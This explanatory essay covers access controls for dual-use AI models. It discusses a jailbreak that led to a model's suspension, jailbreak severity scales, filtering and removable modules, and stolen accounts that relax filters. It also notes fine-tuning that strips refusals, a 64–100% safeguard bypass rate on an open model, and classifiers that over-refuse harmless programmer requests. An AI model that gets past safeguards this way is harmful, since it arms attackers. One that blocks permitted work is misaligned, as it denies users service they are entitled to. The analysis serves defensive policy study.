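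Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes him as saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the ban. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) describes an open letter to the government in which Stamos and 53 other security professionals argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason while adversaries were advancing rapidly. Some signatories work for companies that sell security products and may want access to the best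 models themselves.

The government's worry had some basis, since Anthropic admitted that perfect protection against jailbreaks is probably impossible and that someone would likely find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually. But nationality is a poor way to decide who should have access in the meantime. Even if perfectly enforced, the order would have blocked a French hospital's security engineer and admitted an American extortionist, along with any foreign hacker using a stolen American account. It would also have required providers to collect more documents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

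On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, about 20 at first. It did so at the administration's request but said such a process should not "become the long-term default", and it expected to make the model more widely available within weeks, O'Brien reported.

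The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on June 30, eighteen days after Anthropic withdrew the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

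Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Foreign users got the model back, but the classifier flagged more harmless requests from programmers everywhere during ordinary work and sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

### Who should decide

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding, company by company, who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." An executive order signed earlier that month had set up a government review of up to 30 days before a model's release. The order described participation as voluntary, and the government had not settled the details.

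Leaving the decision to the provider may be no better, because a company earns money by releasing a model and has to judge whether its own safeguards are good enough. It may also know less than intelligence agencies about who is trying to misuse the model. But if officials don't publish their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they acted on technical grounds. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk that year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That dispute gave people reason to wonder about the motives for the June order, though it doesn't show that the order was a punishment.

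Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a law to set out the procedure, with clear rules and decisions based on technical facts. The signatories of the open letter also asked for an open and scientific process. Under such a law, a company could at least find out what it had to fix, and excluded users would know which rule kept them out.

Officials and companies would also need to agree on how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

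- How much more can an attacker do than with tools that are already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does the technique help with?
- How little skill and effort does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on the last, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. An official concerned most with how easily people could find the technique might still have wanted to act, while one concerned mainly with new capabilities would have left Fable 5 online.

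The companies drafting the scale also sell or host AI models, so they have an interest in how these answers are scored. Government testers could check the scores independently. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested the versions of Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the June changes, and Anthropic says the center's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

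## Giving different users different capabilities

When a provider approves a customer, it usually loosens the filters around a model that other people also use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that refusals and classifiers don't change the knowledge stored in the model. An impostor who is approved, or an attacker who gets past the filters, therefore reaches the same knowledge as a legitimate customer.

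A provider could instead give most people a version of the model that lacks dangerous knowledge. Someone who tricked that version into discussing how to alter a virus would get little more than guesses. The abilities included in a user's version are its capability profile. A vaccine laboratory's version might include advanced virology but little about breaking into computers, while a penetration tester's might have the opposite profile. Both versions would perform equally well on all other tasks. Today, people without access to a restricted model may have to use a weaker one even for harmless tasks.

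### A second model for biologists

The simplest way to give two groups of users different capabilities is to run two models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed this for biology. The provider removes biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from the training data and checks that the resulting model is weak in the subject. Everyone can use this model. The provider then fine-tunes a copy on the removed text and offers it to verified users through a separate interface.

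Since few customers need the second model, the provider can watch them closely. Greenblatt assumes that serious help with a biological weapon takes at least hundreds of requests. But suppose it takes only 100, and that human reviewers can read just the most suspicious 0.1% of all requests. If the automated monitors pick out each harmful request with a probability of only 5%, the chance of catching the attacker before the last one is still

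1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

This calculation assumes that each request is an independent chance to catch the attacker, but an attacker who finds a disguise that works will probably reuse it. The calculation also fails if the attacker needs only a few excellent answers, as might be the case with a model that designs toxins better than human experts do.

Greenblatt doesn't propose a second model for cybercrime, because the main model will probably have to be capable of it. Even for fields that are easier to separate, the number of models grows quickly with the number of fields. If there are four sensitive fields, and a customer may or may not need each one, there are 16 possible combinations. Training a leading model from scratch 16 times would be far too expensive. Fine-tuned copies cost less to make, but the provider has to keep each one running even if hardly anyone uses it.

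### Leaving dangerous text out of training

These designs assume that a model lacks knowledge it never saw in training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, and dropped any training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. For one version, a classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final phase and restored those it classed as harmless, which roughly halved the number removed from that phase.

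The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model on subjects other than biology. On questions about dual-use biology, they scored no better than chance when they rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added defences after the main training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid those added defences, but it did not bring back any biology in the filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to recover.

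The team's fine-tuning attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, but the training text was much more expensive. It came from a research collection that cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

A filtered model can still use a paper that someone pastes into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could make use of this by keeping dual-use papers in a database that the model searches only for trusted users. Those users would then have different capabilities without the provider needing a second model. Other users could still paste in papers themselves, but the provider would see them do it.

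Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behavior. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive without special knowledge. By the same reasoning, filtering would probably do little against fraudulent emails, which require only ordinary writing.

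### Modules that a provider can remove

In July 2026, researchers at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for getting many profiles from one training run (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*).

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks, called modules, beside each large one, which becomes the "core". There is one module per layer for each sensitive field. The output of the combined blocks is

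*h*out = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*in) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*in).

Here *h*in is the list of numbers entering the blocks, *E*₁ is the core, and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules. Each *m* is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, and *m*₁ is always 1. Suppose the modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, in that order. A vaccine laboratory would get the settings (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so the combined output would be *E*₁(*h*in) + *E*₂(*h*in). An ordinary user would get (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The four module switches allow 2⁴ = 16 profiles.

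For this to work, knowledge of virology has to end up in the virology module. GRAM steers it there by controlling which parts of the model learn from which text. These were the rules in the main experiment:

| Training text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Virology paper | Core and virology module | Virology module every time, core half the time |
| General text | Core, plus one random module 20% of the time | Every part that made the prediction |

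In these rules, the core is everything in the model outside the modules. Using random modules on general text trains the core to work both with and without them. In an early test without this step, the model's general performance was clearly worse with a module on than with all of them off.

The provider turns modules on or off for each request according to the customer's account. A prompt can't turn a module on, but someone who logs in with the vaccine laboratory's stolen credentials can use the virology module.

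### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure each version by how well it predicts text from a given field, compared with a baseline model trained normally on all the data. They ask how much training the baseline needed to do equally well:

compute ratio = (baseline steps to reach this version's loss) / (baseline steps to reach the baseline's final loss).

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers was 2.17 at step 6,000 and 2.01 at the end. If a version without the virology module has a loss of 2.17, its compute ratio for virology is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. A good profile has ratios near 1 for the abilities the user should have and low ratios for the rest.

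Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the two losses in this example are only 0.16 apart even though the ratio is 0.6. The ratio does not mean that the version has lost 40% of its knowledge. The most useful comparison is with a model that never saw the removed text.

### From children's stories to virology

The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, had their own modules in a small model with 26 million parameters. For comparison, the team trained five filtered models from scratch, one on the 44 general topics and four that each added one of the special topics. It also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that tries to suppress knowledge after training. These are the average compute ratios:

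| Method | General topics | Retained special topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of data filtering in every column. A model trained on thousands of other children's stories can predict much of a story about aliens, so the ratio for removed topics can look high. The effect of turning a module off is easier to see in what the model writes. Given an opening in which a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring outside, the model continued with a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

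The results depend heavily on how often the core learns from the special topics. In the stories test, when the core never learned from them, the ratios were 0.88 for retained topics and 0.69 for removed ones. When it always did, they rose to 1.04 and 0.89. A developer therefore has to give up some quality for approved users to withhold more knowledge from everyone else.

The team then trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text and on both retained and removed fields. With all four modules on, the model was as good at virology as with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with more than one module on at a time.

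Roland and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore a removed field by fine-tuning each version on about half a million tokens from that field. GRAM and the filtered models resisted about equally well, but most of what MaxEnt had suppressed came back. Roland and colleagues describe this attacker as limited and expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore even a filtered model. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much text in their attack.

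GRAM produced five profiles in one training run, while filtering needed five runs, so GRAM used a fifth of the computing for training. Filtering, however, is the alternative that needs the most computing. The team also tested a variant of Greenblatt's design that needs less. It trains one filtered model and then fine-tunes a small adapter for each field. The adapters needed no more computing than GRAM and did about as well in the main test, but they did worse when the team switched on several at once, as a customer working in more than one field would need.

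The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the larger the model, the further its version without virology fell behind the baseline in that subject. In a summary of the work, Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. This matters because a provider worried about weapons needs to know how much help a version can give, which a ratio to an ever stronger baseline doesn't measure.

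The largest of these models is small by current standards, and the team trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. The team measured how well the models predict text, not how well they do real tasks, and it doesn't know how the later training that turns a model into an assistant would affect the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

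### Sorting the training text

Both filtering and GRAM require deciding which documents belong to a sensitive field. With billions of documents, that means using classifiers that need little compute, and these make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged for removal were harmless.

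To cope with such mistakes, Shilov and colleagues developed a forerunner of GRAM with a single removable part. They used it to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore that knowledge, as many as with their strictest data filter. Restoring it in a model treated with an unlearning method took 13 million. But their method also made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

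Roland and colleagues tested GRAM in a similar situation by deleting the labels from half of the training data. The filtered model still learned the sensitive subjects from the unlabelled half, which had to be treated as general text, and its compute ratio for them was 0.85. With GRAM, every module could learn from the unlabelled text, and the ratio was 0.60 once the modules were off. This is probably because the virology module had already learned from labelled papers, which made it the part best suited to virology, so it absorbed most of what the unlabelled papers taught. The researchers have not confirmed this. They also deleted labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to keep missing the same kinds of document, such as a dangerous protocol in an otherwise ordinary thesis.

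### A secret key for public weights

A provider can operate GRAM's switches only on its own computers. A developer that wants to publish its weights could delete the sensitive modules first, but then approved users who download the model wouldn't have them either. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Tiered Language Models, which contain a restricted ability that only people with a secret key can use.

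The key is a list of swaps that rearranges about 5% of the model's weights by exchanging neurons and attention heads between layers. The published file runs as an ordinary model, and applying the key gives it additional abilities. Earlier methods put a password in the prompt, but researchers could bring out the hidden behaviour without the password by fine-tuning the model on a few examples.

The developer has to plan for the key from the start, because swapping parts of a finished model damages it. When the team applied random swaps to 5% of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, its score on a broad exam fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. Training a tiered model takes two stages:

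1. The model learns from public text in both arrangements. The movable weights learn only when the key is applied, so the public arrangement comes to rely on the others.
2. The developer freezes the other weights and trains the movable ones on the restricted material, with the key applied. The loss is *L*private + β × *D*, where *D* measures how far the public arrangement has drifted from its earlier behaviour and β sets how much that counts.

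El Feghali and colleagues tried this on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. In one test, the smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies. It recalled every fact with the key and none without it. The researchers then simulated an attacker who has half of the biographies and fine-tunes the public arrangement on them. After 100 passes, the model still revealed nothing about the other half. Recall also stayed near zero until more than 90% of the key's swaps were correct.

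These attacks were fairly simple, and the team offers no mathematical proof of security. An attacker can identify some of the movable parts from the sizes of the weights, though not how to pair them. Invented biographies are also easy to keep secret because nobody can learn them elsewhere. An attacker who wanted virology knowledge could fine-tune the public model on virology papers without the key, as with any open-weight model.

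If the whole key leaks, anyone with the weights can use the restricted ability. El Feghali and colleagues don't examine this case, beyond noting that real use would require careful key management. They estimate that the key for a model with 100 billion parameters could fit in less than 300 kilobytes, so it would be easy to share. The developer could use a new key for its next model but could not change the key for copies that people already have. Every approved user at a given level would hold the same key, so a leaked copy would not show who had shared it. An approved user could also apply the key and publish the rearranged weights, which others could run without needing the key. With GRAM on a hosted model, by contrast, the provider could close a stolen account or turn off its module.

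### Where one subject ends and another begins

Capability profiles work best when a dangerous skill has little in common with skills that everyone needs. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Cybersecurity is a likely example. Roland and colleagues put research papers on security and cryptography in a module, but the core still learned from ordinary code. A model that can find an ordinary programming error can probably find some security flaws too.

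A capable model might also work out the knowledge that was removed from it. In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether removal would still help once models could derive the knowledge again or keep learning after training. The reply was that an attacker might have to feed the model a huge amount of virology, which the provider of a hosted model could notice and flag.

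Even a perfect module would separate knowledge only by subject, not by what people intend to do with it. A vaccine researcher and an attacker would use the same virology module, so once a provider has switched it on for a customer, the provider has to rely on identity checks, filters and monitoring of the customer's requests to prevent misuse.

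## Trade-offs between the three controls

A provider that tightens one control can often afford to loosen another. How much this achieves depends on who is making the request and on whether an open-weight model could do the same job. The five requesters, from the hospital engineer to the person who downloads a model, meet the three controls very differently:

| Requester | Trusted-user gate | Narrow access rights | Prompt restrictions |
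|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital security engineer | Inconvenience: the engineer has to apply and wait | Do nothing, since text is enough | Stop the request for attack code, unless the provider has approved the engineer |
| Anonymous amateur | Stops them | Do nothing, since text is enough | Stop most attempts |
| Well-funded group with stolen accounts | Inconveniences them: they must replace accounts that the provider closes | Inconvenience them: they can't retrain or copy the model | Inconvenience them, but less if the stolen accounts have relaxed filters |
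| Rival developer | Inconveniences them: each account costs more | Inconvenience them: quotas and hidden reasoning slow the copying | Do nothing, since each question is innocent |
| Downloader of an open-weight model | Does nothing | Do nothing | Filters do nothing; trained refusals are an inconvenience until the downloader removes them |

Prompt restrictions stop both the engineer and the amateur, and only user restrictions can distinguish between them. No control reliably stops the group or the rival, so against these two a provider is mainly trying to make misuse harder and gain time to detect it. User restrictions stop the amateur only on models that have them, and most people use models that anyone can sign up for, where only prompt restrictions apply to the amateur.

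### What a provider gains and gives up

Suppose 9,900 legitimate security workers and 100 malicious people each make one dual-use request. A strict filter catches 95% of the malicious requests but also blocks 40% of the legitimate ones, because the two look similar. A relaxed filter catches only half of the malicious requests and blocks 2% of the legitimate ones. The provider can also screen applicants before giving them access, admitting 90% of the legitimate ones and 5% of the malicious ones.

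| Arrangement | Harmful requests answered, on average | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter, no gate | 5 | 3,960 |
| Gate and relaxed filter | 2.5 | 1,168 |
| Gate and strict filter | 0.25 | 4,554 |

With these invented numbers, the gate lets the provider relax the filter while halving the harmful answers and refusing far fewer honest people. Keeping the strict filter for approved users would be safer still, but then the engineer who applied would gain little from being approved.

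The relaxed filter also makes an approved account more valuable to a thief. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, a thief needs 20 attempts on average to get a harmful answer from an ordinary account, but only two from an approved one. The provider therefore has a tenth as many chances to notice the thief before the first success. It has to put more resources into login security and monitoring, which offsets part of the benefit of relaxing the filter.

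A narrow access right limits the damage an account can do, no matter who is using it. Someone who steals an account that allows fine-tuning may be able to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. If the account gives access only to a code-scanning tool, like the one Anthropic built on Mythos 5, the thief can't use it to direct an attack. But a hospital engineer who needs working attack code to check that a software fix works can't get it from such a tool either.

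Controls that depend on the same account can also fail together. Someone with a stolen login can get past user screening, relax the filters and switch on a virology or cybersecurity module. A provider would therefore be wrong to multiply the failure rates of these controls as if they were independent. A rule that nobody outside the company may copy the weights doesn't depend on the account, so it still holds after a login is stolen.

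### Promote, manage or deny

Differential access, the subject of a 2025 framework for cybersecurity, means choosing these controls so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer can take one of three approaches, which shade into one another:

- **Promote access.** The developer releases the model widely, perhaps with its weights, and encourages defenders to use it through subsidies or early access.
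- **Manage access.** Different groups get different permissions. Makers of operating systems might use the model almost without safeguards. Smaller security firms might write demonstration attacks but not plan a campaign against a particular target, and everyone else would get the ordinary restrictions.
- **Deny by default.** Only a few defenders get access. In the tightest version, a government could keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences for them.

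Under the framework, developers should be more selective with more capable models. The framework uses capability as a proxy for risk because estimating risk directly would require predicting how quickly attackers and defenders would each adopt the model, and how much damage would follow. It rates capability on a scale borrowed from the UK AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) through apprentice and expert to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A developer scores the model in several areas and uses the highest score, so a model that rates 2 at gathering intelligence and 5 at writing malware counts as a 5.

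Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access, because denying everyone creates what the framework calls an "offensive overhang". States and criminals may steal a model or build their own while hospitals and water companies have nothing comparable. Few hospitals or water companies could use a powerful model safely themselves, so it makes sense to give access first to software suppliers and security firms whose work protects many others.

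The rule is practical because a developer can measure capability before release. But a capability score doesn't reflect how many companies have the ability. Under the framework, a developer may therefore prefer to promote access once open models match its own. The developer could then have reason to deny access to a model in April and promote access to the same, unchanged model in September.

In its staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Z.AI had selected security partners evaluate the model for only two weeks before it published the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require lasting registration for their most capable security models. After publishing a model's weights, a developer cannot return that model to managed access.

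### When a blocked attacker can go elsewhere

Restricting a hosted model prevents harm only if the attacker has no equally good substitute. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to misuse a hosted model, and its controls stop 800. If the attackers retry 60% of those on an equally capable open-weight model, 480 go ahead anyway, so the controls prevent only 320.

In general, the number prevented is

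*N* × *s* × (1 − *r* × *q*),

where *N* is the number of attempts, *s* is the share that the controls stop, and *r* is the share of stopped attackers who switch. The last term, *q*, is how well the substitute works compared with the hosted model, with 1 meaning equally well. In the example, that gives 1,000 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 1) = 320. If the open-weight model worked only half as well, the controls would prevent 560.

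A stricter filter also prevents less misuse when attackers can switch to another model. Suppose a provider tightens its filter to block another 100 harmful attempts, but this also refuses another 500 legitimate requests. If attackers have no substitute, the filter refuses five more legitimate requests for each harmful attempt it prevents. If 60% of the attackers switch to an equally capable model, only 40 more attempts fail, and the ratio rises to 12.5 to one. Some legitimate users will switch too, which reduces their inconvenience but means the provider can no longer see what they do.

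For many crimes, someone refused by a hosted model loses almost nothing by using an older open-weight one. Writing a fraudulent email, for example, doesn't require the best model. The capability gap between hosted and open-weight models matters for tasks that only the newest models can do, such as finding unknown software flaws and combining them into an attack.

### How far behind open-weight models are

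Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and hosted models by finding the hosted model that performed about as well as a given open-weight model and comparing their release dates. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a version of that index to cybersecurity. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published two estimates for cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) in December.

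| Estimate | Subject | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Leading models since January | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
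| AISI, December 2026 | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5, counted to the release of the weights |

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests. AISI's July range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as hosted models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025.

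A single figure can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, it did better than GLM-5.2 but reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also describes a test with 41 flaws in the browser software V8. The leading models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did match Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new and better defended simulations. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation.

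*How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. AISI, however, thinks its July tests slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but did worse than both at exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

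Substitutes can also be cheap. At advertised prices, one long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

There is much less evidence for biology. The safety organisation SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind hosted models on both biological and cybersecurity tasks and received no refusals, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. Neither result shows how much the model would help someone make a weapon in a laboratory, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its cybersecurity tests.

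Risk can grow even when the gap in months stays the same, because an attacker who is always five months behind still gets more dangerous tools over time. AISI found in December that the gap had broadly held since July, while openly available models had become more capable.

### Theft of weights

Theft of a hosted model's weights would close the gap immediately, but who benefited would depend on the thief. An intelligence service would probably keep the weights secret, so amateurs would be no better off. A criminal who posted them online would turn the hosted model into an open-weight one.

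Encryption protects the weights while they are stored on a disk or sent across a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that other programs can't read, can protect them during use. Gomes reviews this technology and finds that it works for smaller models but not yet for the largest. Most such environments are in general-purpose processors (CPUs), while large models run on graphics processors (GPUs). In one comparison that Gomes cites, GPUs were on average 12 times as fast as CPUs. Another paper in the review reports that data travelled unencrypted between the two kinds of processor. Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, is among those trying to extend the protection to GPUs.

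A provider can also limit how fast data leaves its servers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights would fill 320 gigabytes. A thief could copy a hosted model of that size in under six minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need almost four days at one megabyte per second. Text answers take up very little space, so a fairly low limit need not slow customers down, though it would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

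Outsiders can't easily tell how well a company protects its weights, because publishing the details would help thieves. Any estimate of how long restrictions will hold therefore includes an unknown chance that theft will suddenly defeat them. Distillation, in which rivals train their own models on a hosted model's answers, can also undermine restrictions, but more slowly. If rivals build open-weight models partly this way, as US agencies allege, then quotas and hidden reasoning may delay the arrival of a substitute as well as protect the company's sales.

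### Restriction as a way to buy time

Supporters of restriction can accept all of this and still argue that a delay of a few months is valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) defends Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview on the ground that it let trusted defenders search critical software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. GLM-5.3 arrived with comparable abilities about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

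Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's own safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and benefits from this comparison, but CAISI and AISI had already found that the safeguards of earlier open-weight models did little to prevent such work. AISI also treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without protections.

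How much a head start is worth depends on how fast defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 flaws, and defenders who have access to it repair a fixed share *f* of the remaining ones each month. After *t* months, the number left for attackers is

10,000 × (1 − *f*)^*t*.

If defenders start with 10,000 flaws and repair 20% of those remaining each month, about 3,300 are left after five months and 2,100 after seven. If they repair only 2% a month, more than 9,000 are left after five months, and two more months make little difference. Restriction is therefore most useful when the provider also helps people repair flaws.

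A repair also has to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped. The attacks required only one click from the victim. An attacker with such a model doesn't have to find the flaw, because the fix shows where it is. Defenders' head start therefore has to last from discovery to installation, and finding more flaws doesn't shorten the later stages.

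Not all attackers have moved to open-weight models. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted malicious operations by people trying to use Claude in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. These people presumably thought Claude offered something that the free alternatives didn't. The evidence is one-sided, though, because attackers who had already switched would not appear in Anthropic's records.

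A short delay may be worth less in biology than in software, because a company can repair software in days if it has to, but nobody can make people immune to a pathogen that quickly. Five months would help only if laboratories and governments used them for something specific, such as better screening of DNA orders. The argument for restriction in biology depends more on a delay of years, or on the possibility that a filtered open-weight model never acquires the missing knowledge.

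### Restriction as a way to lose sight of the risk

Opponents argue that restrictions mostly affect people who obey them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cites a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can reserve powerful hacking tools for well-meaning people. Attackers have already begun to use alternatives. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

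Defenders use open-weight models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a website that distributes them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI system breached it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That is a good reason not to give the gang new tools, but it also suggests that hospitals will struggle to use a five-month head start.

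Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a broader argument that covers limits on publishing weights as well as on using hosted models. Few countries can train a leading model. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer GPUs. Most governments, hospitals and universities must either download a model or send their data to a foreign company. If restrictions prevent them from downloading one, Gomes expects some to accept dependence on a foreign company and others to turn to unofficial tools or to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators.

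Gomes compares weights to encryption software, whose export the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s. Export controls work fairly well for physical goods, which inspectors can trace, and badly for files that anyone can copy. Determined buyers still get around controls on physical goods. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The case is weak evidence about misuse, since most buyers of smuggled chips presumably want to train or run ordinary models.

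The paper's alternative is to put controls into the chips. A chip could keep a signed record of what it has computed, and lose some of its abilities if its owner stopped reporting to a licensing body. Gomes proposes three initial rules:

1. Chips record every training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models run only as registered copies, so that nobody can duplicate them in secret.
3. Chips report their compliance at regular intervals.

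These rules would miss the attack that Gomes considers most important, which is fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals. Gomes criticises European law for relying on the amount of computing used, because this attack needs very little. The first proposed rule has the same weakness, since a short run of harmful fine-tuning would fall below any practical threshold. Chips already in use would also remain outside the rules for years. A government with the power to switch off dangerous computing could also use it against its critics. Gomes acknowledges this danger and hopes to reduce it by requiring several parties to approve each use of the power.

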